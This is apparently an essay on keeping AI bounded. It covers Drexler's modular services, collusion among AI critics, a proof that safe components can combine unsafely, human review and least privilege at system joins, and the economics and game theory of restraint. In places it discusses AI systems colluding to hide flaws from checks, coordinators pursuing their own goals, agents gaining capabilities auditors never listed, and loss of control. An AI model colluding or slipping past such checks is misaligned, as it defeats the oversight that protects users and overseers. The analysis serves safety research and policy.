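Drexler thought this arrangement would be safer for several reasons. As with other modular software, engineers can test each component by itself. They can also ask several systems for competing proposals and have other systems criticise those proposals. The system that develops products is separate from the products, so no single agent both improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

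He thought a component could have broad knowledge and still do only one task. A translation system needs to know about sport, chemistry and people's motives, but it only turns one text into another. Components can also supply knowledge to each other. For example, a self-driving car could use a separate component that has learned from playgrounds about children chasing balls, which happens more often there than on roads.

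Drexler expected people to keep making the important decisions. He accepted that AI would take over where speed is critical, as in missile defence or rapid trading. But strategic decisions allow more time, and a system able to make an excellent decision could equally well offer people several excellent options to choose from. He expected senior people to keep their authority because they would gain little by giving it up.

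The AI industry of 2026 partly resembles this picture. Companies sell many separate services, but a large share of them run on a few general models. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build. He still saw general models as a good basis for focused roles.

### When the whole behaves like an agent

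Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the main objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that separate services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that was superhuman at nearly everything. He also thought a superhuman collection of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a superhuman agent. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

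Many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's view, and he could not see how to split that understanding between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. Neural networks also tend to do better when they learn their own internal divisions than when people specify them. A developer who lets a network do this loses the benefit Drexler wanted, because nobody knows what each part is for. Ngo remarks that if "service" is defined loosely enough, a person is a combination of services, one for each lobe of the brain.

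He also worried about the service that coordinates the others. To manage a long project, it would need to understand the world broadly and plan over months or years. If it pursued a goal, it could use all the other services to that end. Drexler would presumably build the coordinator from bounded parts too, which again raises the question of whether such a design could compete.

Companies might also remove people to gain efficiency. Suppose one AI system recommends a strategy, another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on either's work. The owners then have little reason to keep paying the executive, and may connect the two systems directly and tell them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

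Drexler's report also concedes that people could assemble services into a general agent, that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. His model therefore shows that general capability does not require a general agent, but it gives no assurance that a collection of services will not become one.

### Collusion

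Separate systems might also cooperate against their users. If one system proposes a plan and another is supposed to find its flaws, the check fails when both hide the same flaw.

Drexler argues that designers can make collusion between AI systems very difficult. It is hardest among many different systems that each make a single decision rather than dealing with each other repeatedly, know little about the others and can expose the scheme by refusing to join. Good engineering already favours this arrangement, since diverse critics find more mistakes. A fixed program with no memory of earlier cases cannot negotiate with other systems.

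The value of extra critics depends on how different they are. Suppose each of five critics has a 20% chance of passing a deceptive answer. If they fail independently, all five pass it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they are copies of one model and miss the same deceptive answers, all five pass it one time in five, the same rate as a single critic.

This matters because developers often give several roles to one model. In Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, the same language model proposes a diagnosis and argues against it. Two copies of a model can share an error without colluding or even communicating. The conditions that favour collusion, which Drexler wants to limit, are also more common among agents that work together for days with a shared record of what each has done.

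The danger is smallest for truly narrow systems. A mammogram reader that returns a score and an invoice copier that returns a table have no way to plan together. But they can still cause harm in combination, because doing so does not require planning.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Spera (2026) formally proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that joining safe components can produce an unsafe system. The model starts with a set of capabilities and some rules. Each rule adds a capability when certain others are all present. The *closure* of a set is all the capabilities the system can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

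Take a hospital with two components. One can read patient records but has no connection to the outside. The other can send email to anyone but cannot see the records. The hospital forbids leaking records, and there is a single rule:

read records + send email → leak records

Then:

cl({read records}) = {read records}

cl({send email}) = {send email}

cl({read records, send email}) = {read records, send email, leak records}

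The proof is an example of two components that are each safe alone but unsafe together. It depends on a rule that requires two earlier capabilities to produce a new one. If every capability followed from a single earlier one, one of the parts could already reach anything the joined system could, and testing the parts separately would be enough.

Spera acknowledges that the example is deliberately simple and that security engineers have studied this kind of problem for decades. The theorem is useful because it shows that a composite system can be unsafe even when every part has passed its test. Testing the two parts in the example more carefully does not help, because neither is faulty.

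The theorem shows only that some combinations are dangerous, not that they usually are. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, from two public collections, and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed two or more things at once, so rules with several ingredients are common in practice. The figure doesn't measure how often the result was harmful. For one of the collections, it also relies on an automated method of spotting such steps, which people checked on a 10% sample.

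The model leaves out several features of real systems. In the model, a forbidden capability appears automatically once its ingredients are present, so nobody at the hospital can check an outgoing email and stop it. Capabilities also never disappear, although a real administrator can revoke a password. Everything is either possible or impossible, so a leak that happens daily is treated the same as one that might happen once in a century. Spera leaves probability and attackers who add new tools to future work. The model also assumes that somebody has written down all the rules and everything worth forbidding.

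### Guarding the joins

Defenders of composite systems can respond by adding the safeguards the model leaves out. They can keep people at the points where components meet, restrict what each component may do, and examine the whole system as well as its parts.

Spera's framework can represent a person at the join. It allows human processes to count as capabilities, so the hospital can change its system until the rule has three ingredients:

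read records + send email + human approval → leak records

The two components are now safe together as long as nobody approves a leak. But if the reviewer approves everything, the third ingredient is always present and the old rule applies again.

Reviewers often drift towards approving everything. Gwern points out that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that they lose the skill to check, like drivers who can no longer find their way without directions. The volume of reviews adds to the problem. If components exchange information 1,000 times a day and each review takes two minutes, the hospital needs more than 33 hours of reviewing a day, or at least four full-time reviewers. It can properly review only a few kinds of exchange, such as those that send data outside the building or make payments.

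Limiting permissions takes less attention. Under least privilege, the email component might be able to write only to addresses inside the hospital, which removes one of the conditions for the leak. Removing one condition is enough to prevent any dangerous combination. However, the hospital can then no longer use that component to write to patients.

Spera proves that a group of components is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include one of the smallest dangerous combinations. If the hospital has a complete set of rules, a computer can quickly audit any proposed connection by computing the closure of the whole system. Writing the rules is much harder. A system with 100 capabilities has 161,700 possible groups of three, and somebody has to identify the dangerous ones. General agents make this harder still because they can build their own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's network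 test, and so gain capabilities that no auditor listed.

An audit is therefore far more convincing for a composite of narrow systems, with a short list of fixed functions, than for a team of general agents. An audit goes out of date whenever someone adds a component, changes a permission or installs a new model version.

### Which bounds last

Some limits are part of what a system is, and others depend on people continuing to enforce them:

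| Bound | What keeps it in place | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program only plays chess | It has no other ability | Somebody builds a different program |
| A scan reader only returns a score | Its network has no other output | Somebody lets another system act on the score |
| A model lacks dangerous knowledge | Developers left the texts out of its training data | Somebody trains it further or gives it the missing text |
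| A general model only answers questions | The software around it cannot act | Somebody gives it a login |
| Two components cannot exchange data | The network's settings | An update or a new connection |
| A person approves each payment | Staff time and attention | The reviewer stops reading, or a manager cuts the post |

The chess program and the scan reader are bounded by construction, so their limits last without anyone maintaining them. Leaving knowledge out of a model comes fairly close to being this durable, at least for the small models that researchers have tested. The remaining bounds hold only while somebody maintains them, and a decision that seems minor at the time can remove any of them.

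Narrow systems stay narrow, so the claim that people can keep AI bounded is well founded for narrow systems that work alone. Owners who connect several of them have to maintain the limits on the combined system, even though each part stays limited without upkeep. Owners who put a general model in a narrow role have to maintain its limits from the start, and customers' enthusiasm for personal agents suggests that many owners will prefer to loosen those limits.

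Regular maintenance can keep a system bounded. Aircraft also become dangerous without maintenance, so airlines service them on a schedule and keep records that they expect inspectors to read. A hospital could treat its AI systems the same way, with a named person responsible for each connection and a new audit after every change. Without such a routine, a missing limit can go unnoticed for a long time, because the system usually works just as well without it, and often better.

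## Human labour as an alternative to human-level and superhuman AI

A hospital that uses AI only to read scans and draft reports still needs someone to calm frightened patients, argue with insurers and work out why a treatment has failed. People do this work now, and the case for restraint depends on whether they can keep doing much of it without anyone having to build a human-level system. Some supporters argue that people are cheaper than such systems, others that the world already has plenty of people, and others that important decisions need someone who can be held accountable. People often treat these as a single argument, but one can be wrong even if the others are right.

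### The argument from cost

The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett saw no reason in principle why a machine could not be conscious. He regarded human beings as a sort of robot, and in the 1990s he worked with an MIT team building Cog, a humanoid robot designed to learn from experience as an infant does. But in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (Dennett, 1994), he expected that conscious robots would probably always "cost too much to make". He added that nobody will ever assemble a gall bladder from individual atoms either, although it consists only of atoms. In a debate published in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), he compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which engineers could build but never will because it would be expensive and foolish.

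A reader commenting on *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* in 2015 argued that a self-aware machine would be a poor investment because it might decide to make digital art instead of doing its job. People can also refuse to work, but they are "far cheaper to make", so it hardly matters if a few become monks. The reader thought the idea might have come from Dennett. Other readers replied that an AI able to trade successfully in financial markets could repay a very large investment, and that hard problems sometimes have cheap solutions, as when two men from a bicycle shop built the first aeroplane.

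The phrase "cheaper to make" leaves out who pays. An employer who hires a nurse pays her wages, but her parents and the taxpayer paid for the two decades of care and schooling that made her employable, and society has to pay that again for every nurse. A developer pays to train a model once and can then copy it, so it is more useful to compare what it costs to get a task done than what it costs to make one machine or one person.

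Dennett's prediction was about conscious robots, and it may still be right, but it has little bearing on the cost of intelligence. In the 2019 debate he put IBM's quiz-playing program Watson at less than 1% of an intelligent, conscious AI, and thought that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work. He may have been right about the effort, but a thousand engineers do ten person-centuries of work every year, and companies were willing to pay for it. Seven years later they sell general-purpose agents to the public, without having had to settle whether those agents are conscious.

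### The argument from abundance

Dennett later relied more on the argument that there are already enough people. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he writes that there is "a surfeit of natural conscious agents" for any task that society ought to reserve for them, and that people need intelligent tools from AI. Aguirre makes the same point about expertise in his remark about nuclear physicists. *Keep The Future Human* adds that nobody needs a server farm full of digital geniuses, because AI tools can help to bring out the genius of millions of people.

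Some people on internet forums argue more bluntly that the Earth already has about eight billion general intelligences, many of whom will work for a few dollars an hour. If minds were scarce, they say, the price of ordinary mental work would be rising sharply, and hundreds of millions of capable people would not be struggling to find a decent job.

This is a good question for anyone who expects human-level AI to transform the economy merely by adding more minds. Part of the answer is that particular skills can be scarce even when people are plentiful. Very few of those eight billion can treat a rare cancer, and training another specialist takes many years. People without good jobs may also lack equipment, or permission to live where the work is. But the sceptics also have a point, because much research is limited by materials, money and slow experiments. There, extra minds, whether human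 or AI, will help less than their number suggests.

Dennett's version also has a gap, because he counts conscious agents, and a surplus of conscious beings does not show that the world has enough intelligence. A company that wants its accounts done needs the figures to be right, whether or not its accountant is conscious. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, sent a question to the 2019 debate about agents that might be as competent in the real world as AlphaGo is at Go, without being conscious. Brockman records Dennett agreeing that very intelligent systems need not be conscious in any interesting way.

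Dennett also opposed general AI, which he called possible but undesirable. Separately, he worried that long before superintelligence, people would come to depend on ordinary AI tools and lose abilities they had stopped using. He remembered learning a method for calculating square roots that almost nobody uses now, and feared that many more important skills would be lost in the same way. If he is right, the supply of skilled people is not fixed. A hospital that plans to fall back on its staff has to keep them in practice, including by giving them some work that a machine could do more cheaply.

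### The argument from responsibility

Dennett wanted "intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues", because a colleague can take moral responsibility for a decision. He once asked students at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not an owner's. The difficulty was making the robot responsible for what it promised, not making it understand the clauses or hold a pen. Small children cannot sign such contracts either, because the law does not hold them responsible for their promises.

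Dennett thought that robots, like Superman, are too invulnerable to make credible promises. A promise is credible partly because whoever makes it has something to lose by breaking it. Locking up an AI barely inconveniences it, and dismantling it does not kill it if somebody has kept a copy of the software.

One might object that companies can sign contracts even though they cannot be imprisoned, because they have money to lose, and that a law could let an AI system own money too. Dennett would presumably have answered that a company's owners mind losing their money, whereas an AI system would not unless somebody built it to mind and made sure it could not remove that feature.

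Dennett's argument supports keeping a person in charge, which does not require people to do the work. A pharmacist, for example, can take responsibility for pills that a machine counted. Dennett proposed licensing and insuring the people who operate AI systems, as society does with pharmacists and crane operators, and refusing a licence to anyone who could not find a system's weaknesses. Under such rules, a few responsible people might oversee a great deal of automated work, so little human labour could be needed.

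People are not always better at making these decisions, either. Dennett asked the debate's audience to imagine being charged with a terrible crime and choosing between a jury, a judge and an AI. Chalmers replied that he would avoid a hungry judge just before lunch. Still, unlike the other two arguments, the argument from responsibility does not weaken when machines become cheaper or more skilful.

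### When a machine is cheaper

The argument from cost can be written as an inequality. A machine is cheaper than a person when

F/n + m < w × h

F is the fixed cost of building the system, n is the number of tasks it will do, and m is the cost of running it for one task. A worker costs w per hour and takes h hours to do the task. The comparison is fair only if the system and the worker do the task equally well.

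When w × h is greater than m, the inequality can be rearranged to give the number of tasks at which the machine starts to pay:

n > F / (w × h − m)

As an invented example, suppose a system costs $1 million to build and $1 per task to run, and a person needs half an hour for the same task.

| Hourly cost of the worker | Cost of the worker per task | Tasks needed before the machine is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
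| $20 | $10 | About 111,000 |
| $4 | $2 | 1 million |
| $2 | $1 | No number is enough |

People keep their advantage over a machine if the task is rare, they earn little, or the machine is expensive to run. Being good at the task helps them only where they do it better than the machine or where skill makes them faster.

### A day of physics for $2.33

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring speciality considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right without hints, for a total of $116.28, or $2.33 per calculation. A customer pays nothing separately towards building the model, so that price replaces the whole left side of the inequality. An expert who takes eight hours would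 have to work for less than 30 cents an hour to be cheaper.

Somebody still has to state the problem and look over the answer. If that takes a physicist an hour at $50, the calculation costs about $52 with the machine, compared with $400 for eight hours of the physicist's time.

The other systems in the test show why the comparison requires equal quality. All of these agents could search the web.

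| Agent | Correct, out of 50 | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116.28 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240.43 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95.01 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37.42 | $1.39 |

DeepSeek's model failed on 23 problems, and a user would not know which ones. If an expert needs a day to find out, the saving from the model's lower price disappears. Astra failed on only one, so a user who trusted every answer would rarely be misled. In several cases where Astra at first seemed wrong, the specialists found the mistake in their own solution.

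These were well-defined calculations using known methods, and the machine did not choose them. Chandra and colleagues say physicists still have to decide which questions are interesting, turn them into calculations and notice when an easier problem would be just as useful. They also report, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are poor at this. The result therefore fits Aguirre's picture of physicists with better tools quite well, but it rules out the idea that people are the cheap way to do the calculating.

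It also shows how human expertise might decline. Supervisors used to give such problems to new researchers, who learned the methods and sometimes got an original result to publish. Chandra and colleagues think this is no longer appropriate unless everyone understands that the purpose is practice. Universities can pay students to practise, but they will have to do so deliberately, because nobody needs the answers any more.

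Suppose a company wants to rewrite a large program. A team of five engineers who each cost $200,000 a year would need a year to do it by hand, for a total of $1 million. With AI that costs $100,000 to run, the same team would finish in four months, for a total of about $433,000.

The team's time and the AI bill together cost about $433,000. Without AI, people would be cheaper only if they could do the job in five months or less instead of a year.

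### Why bodies change the sum

Physical work is different because every extra robot requires motors, sensors and repairs, whereas a developer can copy software almost for free. Much of a robot's cost therefore belongs in m instead of F and does not shrink as more customers buy one.

A hypothetical hotel-cleaning robot that costs $60,000, lasts 10,000 hours and needs another $4 an hour for power, repairs and supervision would cost $10 an hour in total. If it takes an hour to clean a room and a person takes half an hour, the robot costs $10 per room, compared with $12.50 for a cleaner who costs $25 an hour and $7.50 for one who costs $15. Better software could make the robot faster, but it would not eliminate the cost of the hardware.

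Low-paid workers kept existing machines out of the cotton fields of the American South. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) reports that tractors could replace mules for planting and cultivating cotton, cutting the labour required by about 30%. Northern farmers had mechanised wheat threshing in the 19th century, yet Southern planters hardly used tractors before the 1930s. If a planter spent $1,000 a year on labour for this work, for example, a tractor would save him $300, so it was worth having only if it cost less than $300 a year more than the mules.

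The real saving was often smaller because no machine could yet pick the cotton. Planters needed many workers at harvest and kept them on annual contracts, so a tractor saved hours in spring that the planter had already paid for. Modern employers face the same problem. An AI system that saves a nurse ten minutes an hour doesn't reduce the hospital's wage bill if she has to be on the ward anyway, although it may give her more time with patients.

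### What happened when cheap labour left

If low wages discourage employers from adopting machines, a sudden loss of workers should lead them to adopt more. Hornbeck and Naidu tested this using the Mississippi flood of 1927, when the river broke through its levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. Many Black farm workers left the flooded counties for good. By 1930 the Black share of the population in those counties had fallen by about 14% compared with similar nearby counties that did not flood, and it was still lower in 1970.

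The value of farm equipment in the flooded counties had recovered by 1930, and by 1940 it was well above the level expected from the comparison counties. Farms in the flooded counties also grew larger and bought more tractors, though slowly at first. The difference was about 0.04 tractors per farm in 1940 and 0.17 in 1954.

Flooded counties might have developed differently even without the flood, because land beside a large river differs from land further away. Hornbeck and Naidu therefore compared counties near other large Southern rivers with counties further from them, and found no similar changes after 1927. They also controlled for soil, terrain and distance from the Mississippi. The evidence is good for the early effect but weaker for the 1950s and later, because many other things were changing in Southern farming.

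A second test came when the United States ended the bracero programme on December 31, 1964, mainly to raise the wages of American farm workers. Under the programme, Mexican workers had come to American farms for a few weeks or months at a time, and by the 1950s almost half a million arrived each year.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, calculated how much excluding braceros should have raised farm wages in a state where they made up 30% of seasonal farm labour. The predicted rise was about 12% if farmers could change nothing else, about 3% if they could adjust the amount of equipment they used but not their methods, and possibly zero if they could switch to methods that needed fewer workers.

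Clemens and colleagues used government archives to find the number of braceros in each state, then compared states that had relied on them heavily with states that had not. They could reject the predicted rise in wages, and could not distinguish the actual effect from zero. This is probably because farmers adopted labour-saving machinery and switched to crops that needed less work. Their evidence for this is only suggestive, but it agrees with what happened after the flood.

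Both studies support the claim that plentiful cheap labour slows automation, but they examine whether farmers buy machines, not whether engineers invent them. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was probably too small to have prompted new inventions. AI developers sell worldwide, so low wages in one country may delay the use of their products there without giving them much reason to stop building them, since customers in high-wage countries can pay for the development.

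### One bakery or the whole economy

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated what American firms would have to spend to automate visual tasks, such as checking products for defects, with computer vision. At the costs of the time, automation would have been cheaper than human labour for tasks that made up only about 23% of the pay for such work.

"Beyond AI Exposure: Which Tasks are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?" gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. They spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a camera system that did this perfectly would save roughly $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Although the task is simple, human labour is cheaper because a single bakery checks too few ingredients to recover the system's cost.

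*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by letting firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm may do best to stop short of full automation. In the paper's model, a small system that sorts images into two categories replaces about 80% of the human work on the task. With 500 categories, a system of the same size replaces only 35%.

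If every firm has to build its own system, automation makes sense for 10.8% of the pay that goes to visual work, mostly in tasks where people still do part of the work. If one system can serve everyone in the economy who does the same task, the figure is 99.6%. The two cases assume the same systems and workers, and differ only in how widely each system is shared.

The second figure is an upper limit, since a camera trained in one factory may not work in another. Visual work of this kind accounts for less than 4% of all American pay. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often last rather than lead to full automation, but their results support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. If one system served the whole economy, full automation would be the cheapest choice for 95.8% of the pay.

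The cost of custom systems is a problem for anyone who hopes that economics will favour restraint. A small buyer often cannot afford a narrow system built for its own needs, so it will either keep its workers or rent a system that many customers share, such as a general-purpose model. Narrow systems can also be shared if the task is the same everywhere, as with a mammogram reader that a company sells to many hospitals, so cost rules them out only for unusual local tasks.

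### Copies, speed and falling prices

A company that has trained one human-level AI worker can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the computers for them, whereas earlier labour-saving machines arrived one at a time. A thousand copies working day and night for a year put in 8.76 million hours. A person works perhaps 1,800 hours a year, so the copies do the work of nearly 4,900 people even if they are no faster than a person. If they are ten times faster, they do the work of almost 49,000.

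They would also cost money to run, and for many jobs the world has 49,000 people available to do the work instead. But those people have to be found, trained and managed, and they can't take a chain of steps that takes one person ten months and finish it in one, because each step has to wait for the one before. Chalmers, like Drexler, expected AI to act without waiting for people where speed decides who wins, as in finance and war.

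The other problem is that AI is getting cheaper while human wages are not falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an AI system that now costs 100 times as much as a person would match the person's cost in a little over three years, and one that costs 1,000 times as much would do so in about five. Users' bills may fall more slowly, because people often switch to larger models that do more computing, and the estimate does not cover robot hardware. But for work at a computer, any cost advantage people have over AI is likely to be temporary, so a plan that depends on it needs to include an estimate of how long it will last.

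### Many minds and one exceptional mind

Some problems cannot be solved by adding more people. Ten people can dig a ditch about ten times as fast as one, but ten average chess players voting on each move will not play as well as a world champion. AI has now solved mathematical problems that had stayed open for generations, even though many mathematicians were willing to work on them.

A combination of knowledge can be rare even when each part is common. Suppose one person in a thousand has mastered each of three fields, and mastering one makes a person no more likely to master another. Then about eight people on Earth, or one in a billion, have mastered all three. If a problem requires one person to know all three fields, only those eight are candidates, and most of them are probably unavailable. Chandra and colleagues believe that no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their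 50 problems, yet one AI model solved nearly all of them.

People usually cover several fields by working in teams of specialists who pool what they know, and modern science depends on this. Teams work well when each specialist can finish a part and hand it over, but less well when the important step is to notice that an idea from one field resembles a difficulty in another, since a specialist cannot ask about an idea she has never encountered. However, Keep The Future Human does not propose that people work unaided. A biologist who can ask an AI tool with broad knowledge about chemistry has some of the breadth she lacks, while still deciding for herself what to do with the answer.

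The case for restraint depends on how people with bounded AI compare with a human-level system that works without them. Nobody has run that comparison on open research problems, where it would be most informative. The physics results show that a general model adds a great deal to what people can do, but a person could have asked it every question involved.

### Cheap labour and poor people

An argument that relies on low wages is uncomfortable because wages may be low for bad reasons. In the flooded South, planters interfered with the labour market. Relief camps run by local landowners held nearly half of the Black population in the flooded areas of three states. Guards forced people to work and brought back those who tried to leave. The Red Cross told plantation owners how to apply to get their workers back. In May 1927, the National Guard whipped 21 workers who had tried to escape from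 a camp.

The planters had a reason to resist. Hornbeck and Naidu found no large immediate rise in the value of farmland after the workers left. Such a rise would be expected if landowners had thought that mechanising would make them richer. The old system suited them, and it lasted partly because they could use force and the law to keep workers from leaving. A society that wanted cheap labour to hold back machines would give employers a similar interest in keeping people poor.

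Supporters of restraint do not have to favour low pay. The arguments from abundance and responsibility work just as well if people are well paid, and a country could decide to pay nurses generously even where a machine would be cheaper. But then the cost argument no longer helps, and the extra money has to come from taxes, higher prices or lower profits. If people instead tried to compete on price, an expert would have to accept less than 30 cents an hour to undercut Astra at physics.

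Keep The Future Human predicts that even with restraint, AI tools will displace many workers over a period of years. It suggests a basic income or a share in assets for everyone, and a change in culture so that society rewards human work that is hard to automate. These policies would make human labour a choice about how to live that society pays for, rather than a way for employers to save money.

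It is also unclear whether anyone should have to do certain jobs. Dennett thought that caring for old people who cannot look after themselves was "not a good life" for most workers, and perhaps worse than operating an old telephone exchange, so he expected AI to take it over. Yet he disliked the idea of millions of old people settling for an artificial companion. There were already plenty of conscious agents who could do the job, but few would want it on the terms available. Better pay and shorter shifts would change that more surely than a larger population.

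### Human-level and superhuman systems

These arguments all apply more strongly to human-level AI than to superhuman AI. By definition, a human-level system does what people can already do. It may be cheaper, faster or more willing, so its value on a task is at most the money saved by not employing a person, plus the value of having the result sooner. If it does for $50 what a person does for $400, the gain is $350. When labour is plentiful and cheap, the gain shrinks, and even a modest risk may outweigh it.

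That calculation assumes that somebody would have paid the $400, but often nobody would. A physicist who can get a calculation for a few dollars will ask for many that were never worth a day of an expert's time. The results are a real benefit, even though a person could have produced any one of them. People could not have produced them all, so the option of using human labour weakens the case for human-level AI but does not remove it.

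A generally superhuman system may have no human labour to be compared with. If nobody can do a task, no number of hours would complete it, and low wages make no difference. For example, a patient with a disease that no researcher has learned to treat isn't helped by researchers being easy to hire. Opponents of superhuman AI need a different argument, such as that it is too dangerous, or that people with better tools will find the treatment later and the delay is worth accepting.

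The line between human-level and superhuman AI is less firm than the definitions suggest. Thousands of copies of a human-level system, running quickly and sharing what they learn, could finish in a year what would take a profession decades, and the group as a whole could reasonably be called superhuman. The argument for using human labour instead is therefore strongest when a company would use only a few copies of a human-level system for work that people already do well, such as running a ward or teaching a class, and it weakens as the number of copies grows.

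## Whether developers can hold back, and what waiting costs

Even if people with bounded AI could do everything society needs, a company might still build a generally superhuman system, because it will consider its own gain, which can be large. In September 2026, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus contained a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

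### Society's needs and a developer's gains

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to build such a system. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. So both build and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

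"Society does not need it" is a claim about the total in this table, which is highest (6) when both developers hold back. A single developer can still gain by building it, because 4 is more than 3. Evidence about mammograms or protein shapes can therefore support the claim about society without showing that developers have nothing to gain.

The table may not describe every developer. One who expects superhuman AI to do mostly good may prefer the outcome where both build, in which case the two share no interest in restraint. Others take that outcome as given. Yudkowsky, for example, assumes in his minimality principle that rivals will soon build the same thing.

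### What would change the choice

The next table changes one thing at a time. Its last two columns show whether A does better by holding back, first when B holds back and then when B builds.

| Change | A's payoff from building alone | Hold back if B does? | Hold back if B builds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | No | No |
| Inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a secret project before it finishes | 2.5 | Yes | No |
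| Anyone who builds expects to pay 2 in damages | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone gets −6 | −1 | Yes | No |
| If anyone builds, everyone certainly gets −6 | −6 | Yes | Makes no difference |

For the second row, suppose B starts building as soon as inspectors catch A. A then gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets by holding back. With these payoffs, any chance of detection above one in three makes holding back the better choice for A. But if A expects B to build, A should still build. Inspection can therefore keep a pause going once both sides have joined it, but each side also needs a reason to think the other will join.

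Of the changes considered here, only liability makes holding back the better choice for a developer whatever its rival does. It requires a court with power over both developers, which exists for two American companies but not for the United States and China. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages deters it less when the possible harm is very large.

The fourth row describes fear of losing control. At 50%, fear is enough to stop a developer whose rival has stopped. If the rival is building, the danger exists whether or not the developer builds too (assuming a second builder does not add to it), so the developer may as well build and share in any benefits. So a company can sincerely think the technology might kill everyone and still build it. Anthropic's position is consistent with this pattern. Basu describes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the industry's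 most prominent advocate of slowing down.

Aguirre wants governments to believe something close to the last row. Keep The Future Human calls the contest between the United States and China "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first". He argues that a country that built superintelligence would be no more able to control it than anyone else, and compares people commanding such a system to a fern trying to run General Motors. In his view, the US government and the Chinese Communist Party would each lose control of their own country.

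Aguirre's plan therefore starts with at least the United States and China each deciding, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. An agreement with inspections would then assure each country that the other was complying. As a precedent, he cites the fact that armies have not raised cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though he thinks they probably could. He admits that outsiders have a poor record of stopping a major power from developing something it badly wants.

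This plan is consistent with the table, but it requires a lot of agreement. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 50% still has a reason to race if it expects its rival to race, and many officials would put the chance far lower.

### Limits on computing power

Aguirre proposes that governments limit the computation used for AI, because they can count it much more easily than they can measure intelligence. Developers would report any model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) in total or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The hard limits would start at 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. In early 2025, he estimated that reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP per second took about 100 of Nvidia's newest chips, worth about $5 million. The hard speed limit therefore corresponds to roughly 10,000 of those chips, worth half a billion dollars.

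The speed limit covers all the networks connected in one system. It would therefore also restrict a large group of human-level copies working together.

Enforcement looks feasible because few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Aguirre proposes that the chips carry locks like those in phones. A chip might need a new licence after a set amount of computation, or connect only to approved chips. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres.

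The limit would weaken over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, then after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ FLOP what had taken almost 10²⁹, and governments would have to cut the limit about a hundredfold to keep its effect. He accepts that computation might eventually stop being a useful measure, and that regulators would then have to judge capabilities and risks directly.

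The proposal also assumed that governments would act early. In March 2025, no trained system had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP. If today's leading models exceed that limit, a government that adopted it now would have to withdraw products that people already depend on, which Aguirre himself expects to be exceedingly difficult.

### Liability that favours narrow systems

Aguirre thinks lawmakers could introduce liability much faster than a full system of regulation. For systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, he proposes *strict* liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Many legal systems already apply this rule to people who use explosives or keep wild animals. The liability would also be *joint and several*, so a victim could claim full compensation from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among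 themselves. In some cases executives would face criminal charges, and a judge could halt a project that was endangering the public.

A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow or passive, or that it has sufficient guarantees of safety and control. The developer would still face ordinary liability, which depends on fault. Self-driving cars and capable general models that only answer questions would stay under their existing rules. This is the most direct reward for building bounded systems in any of the proposals, and no official would have to decide in advance how much intelligence a task needs.

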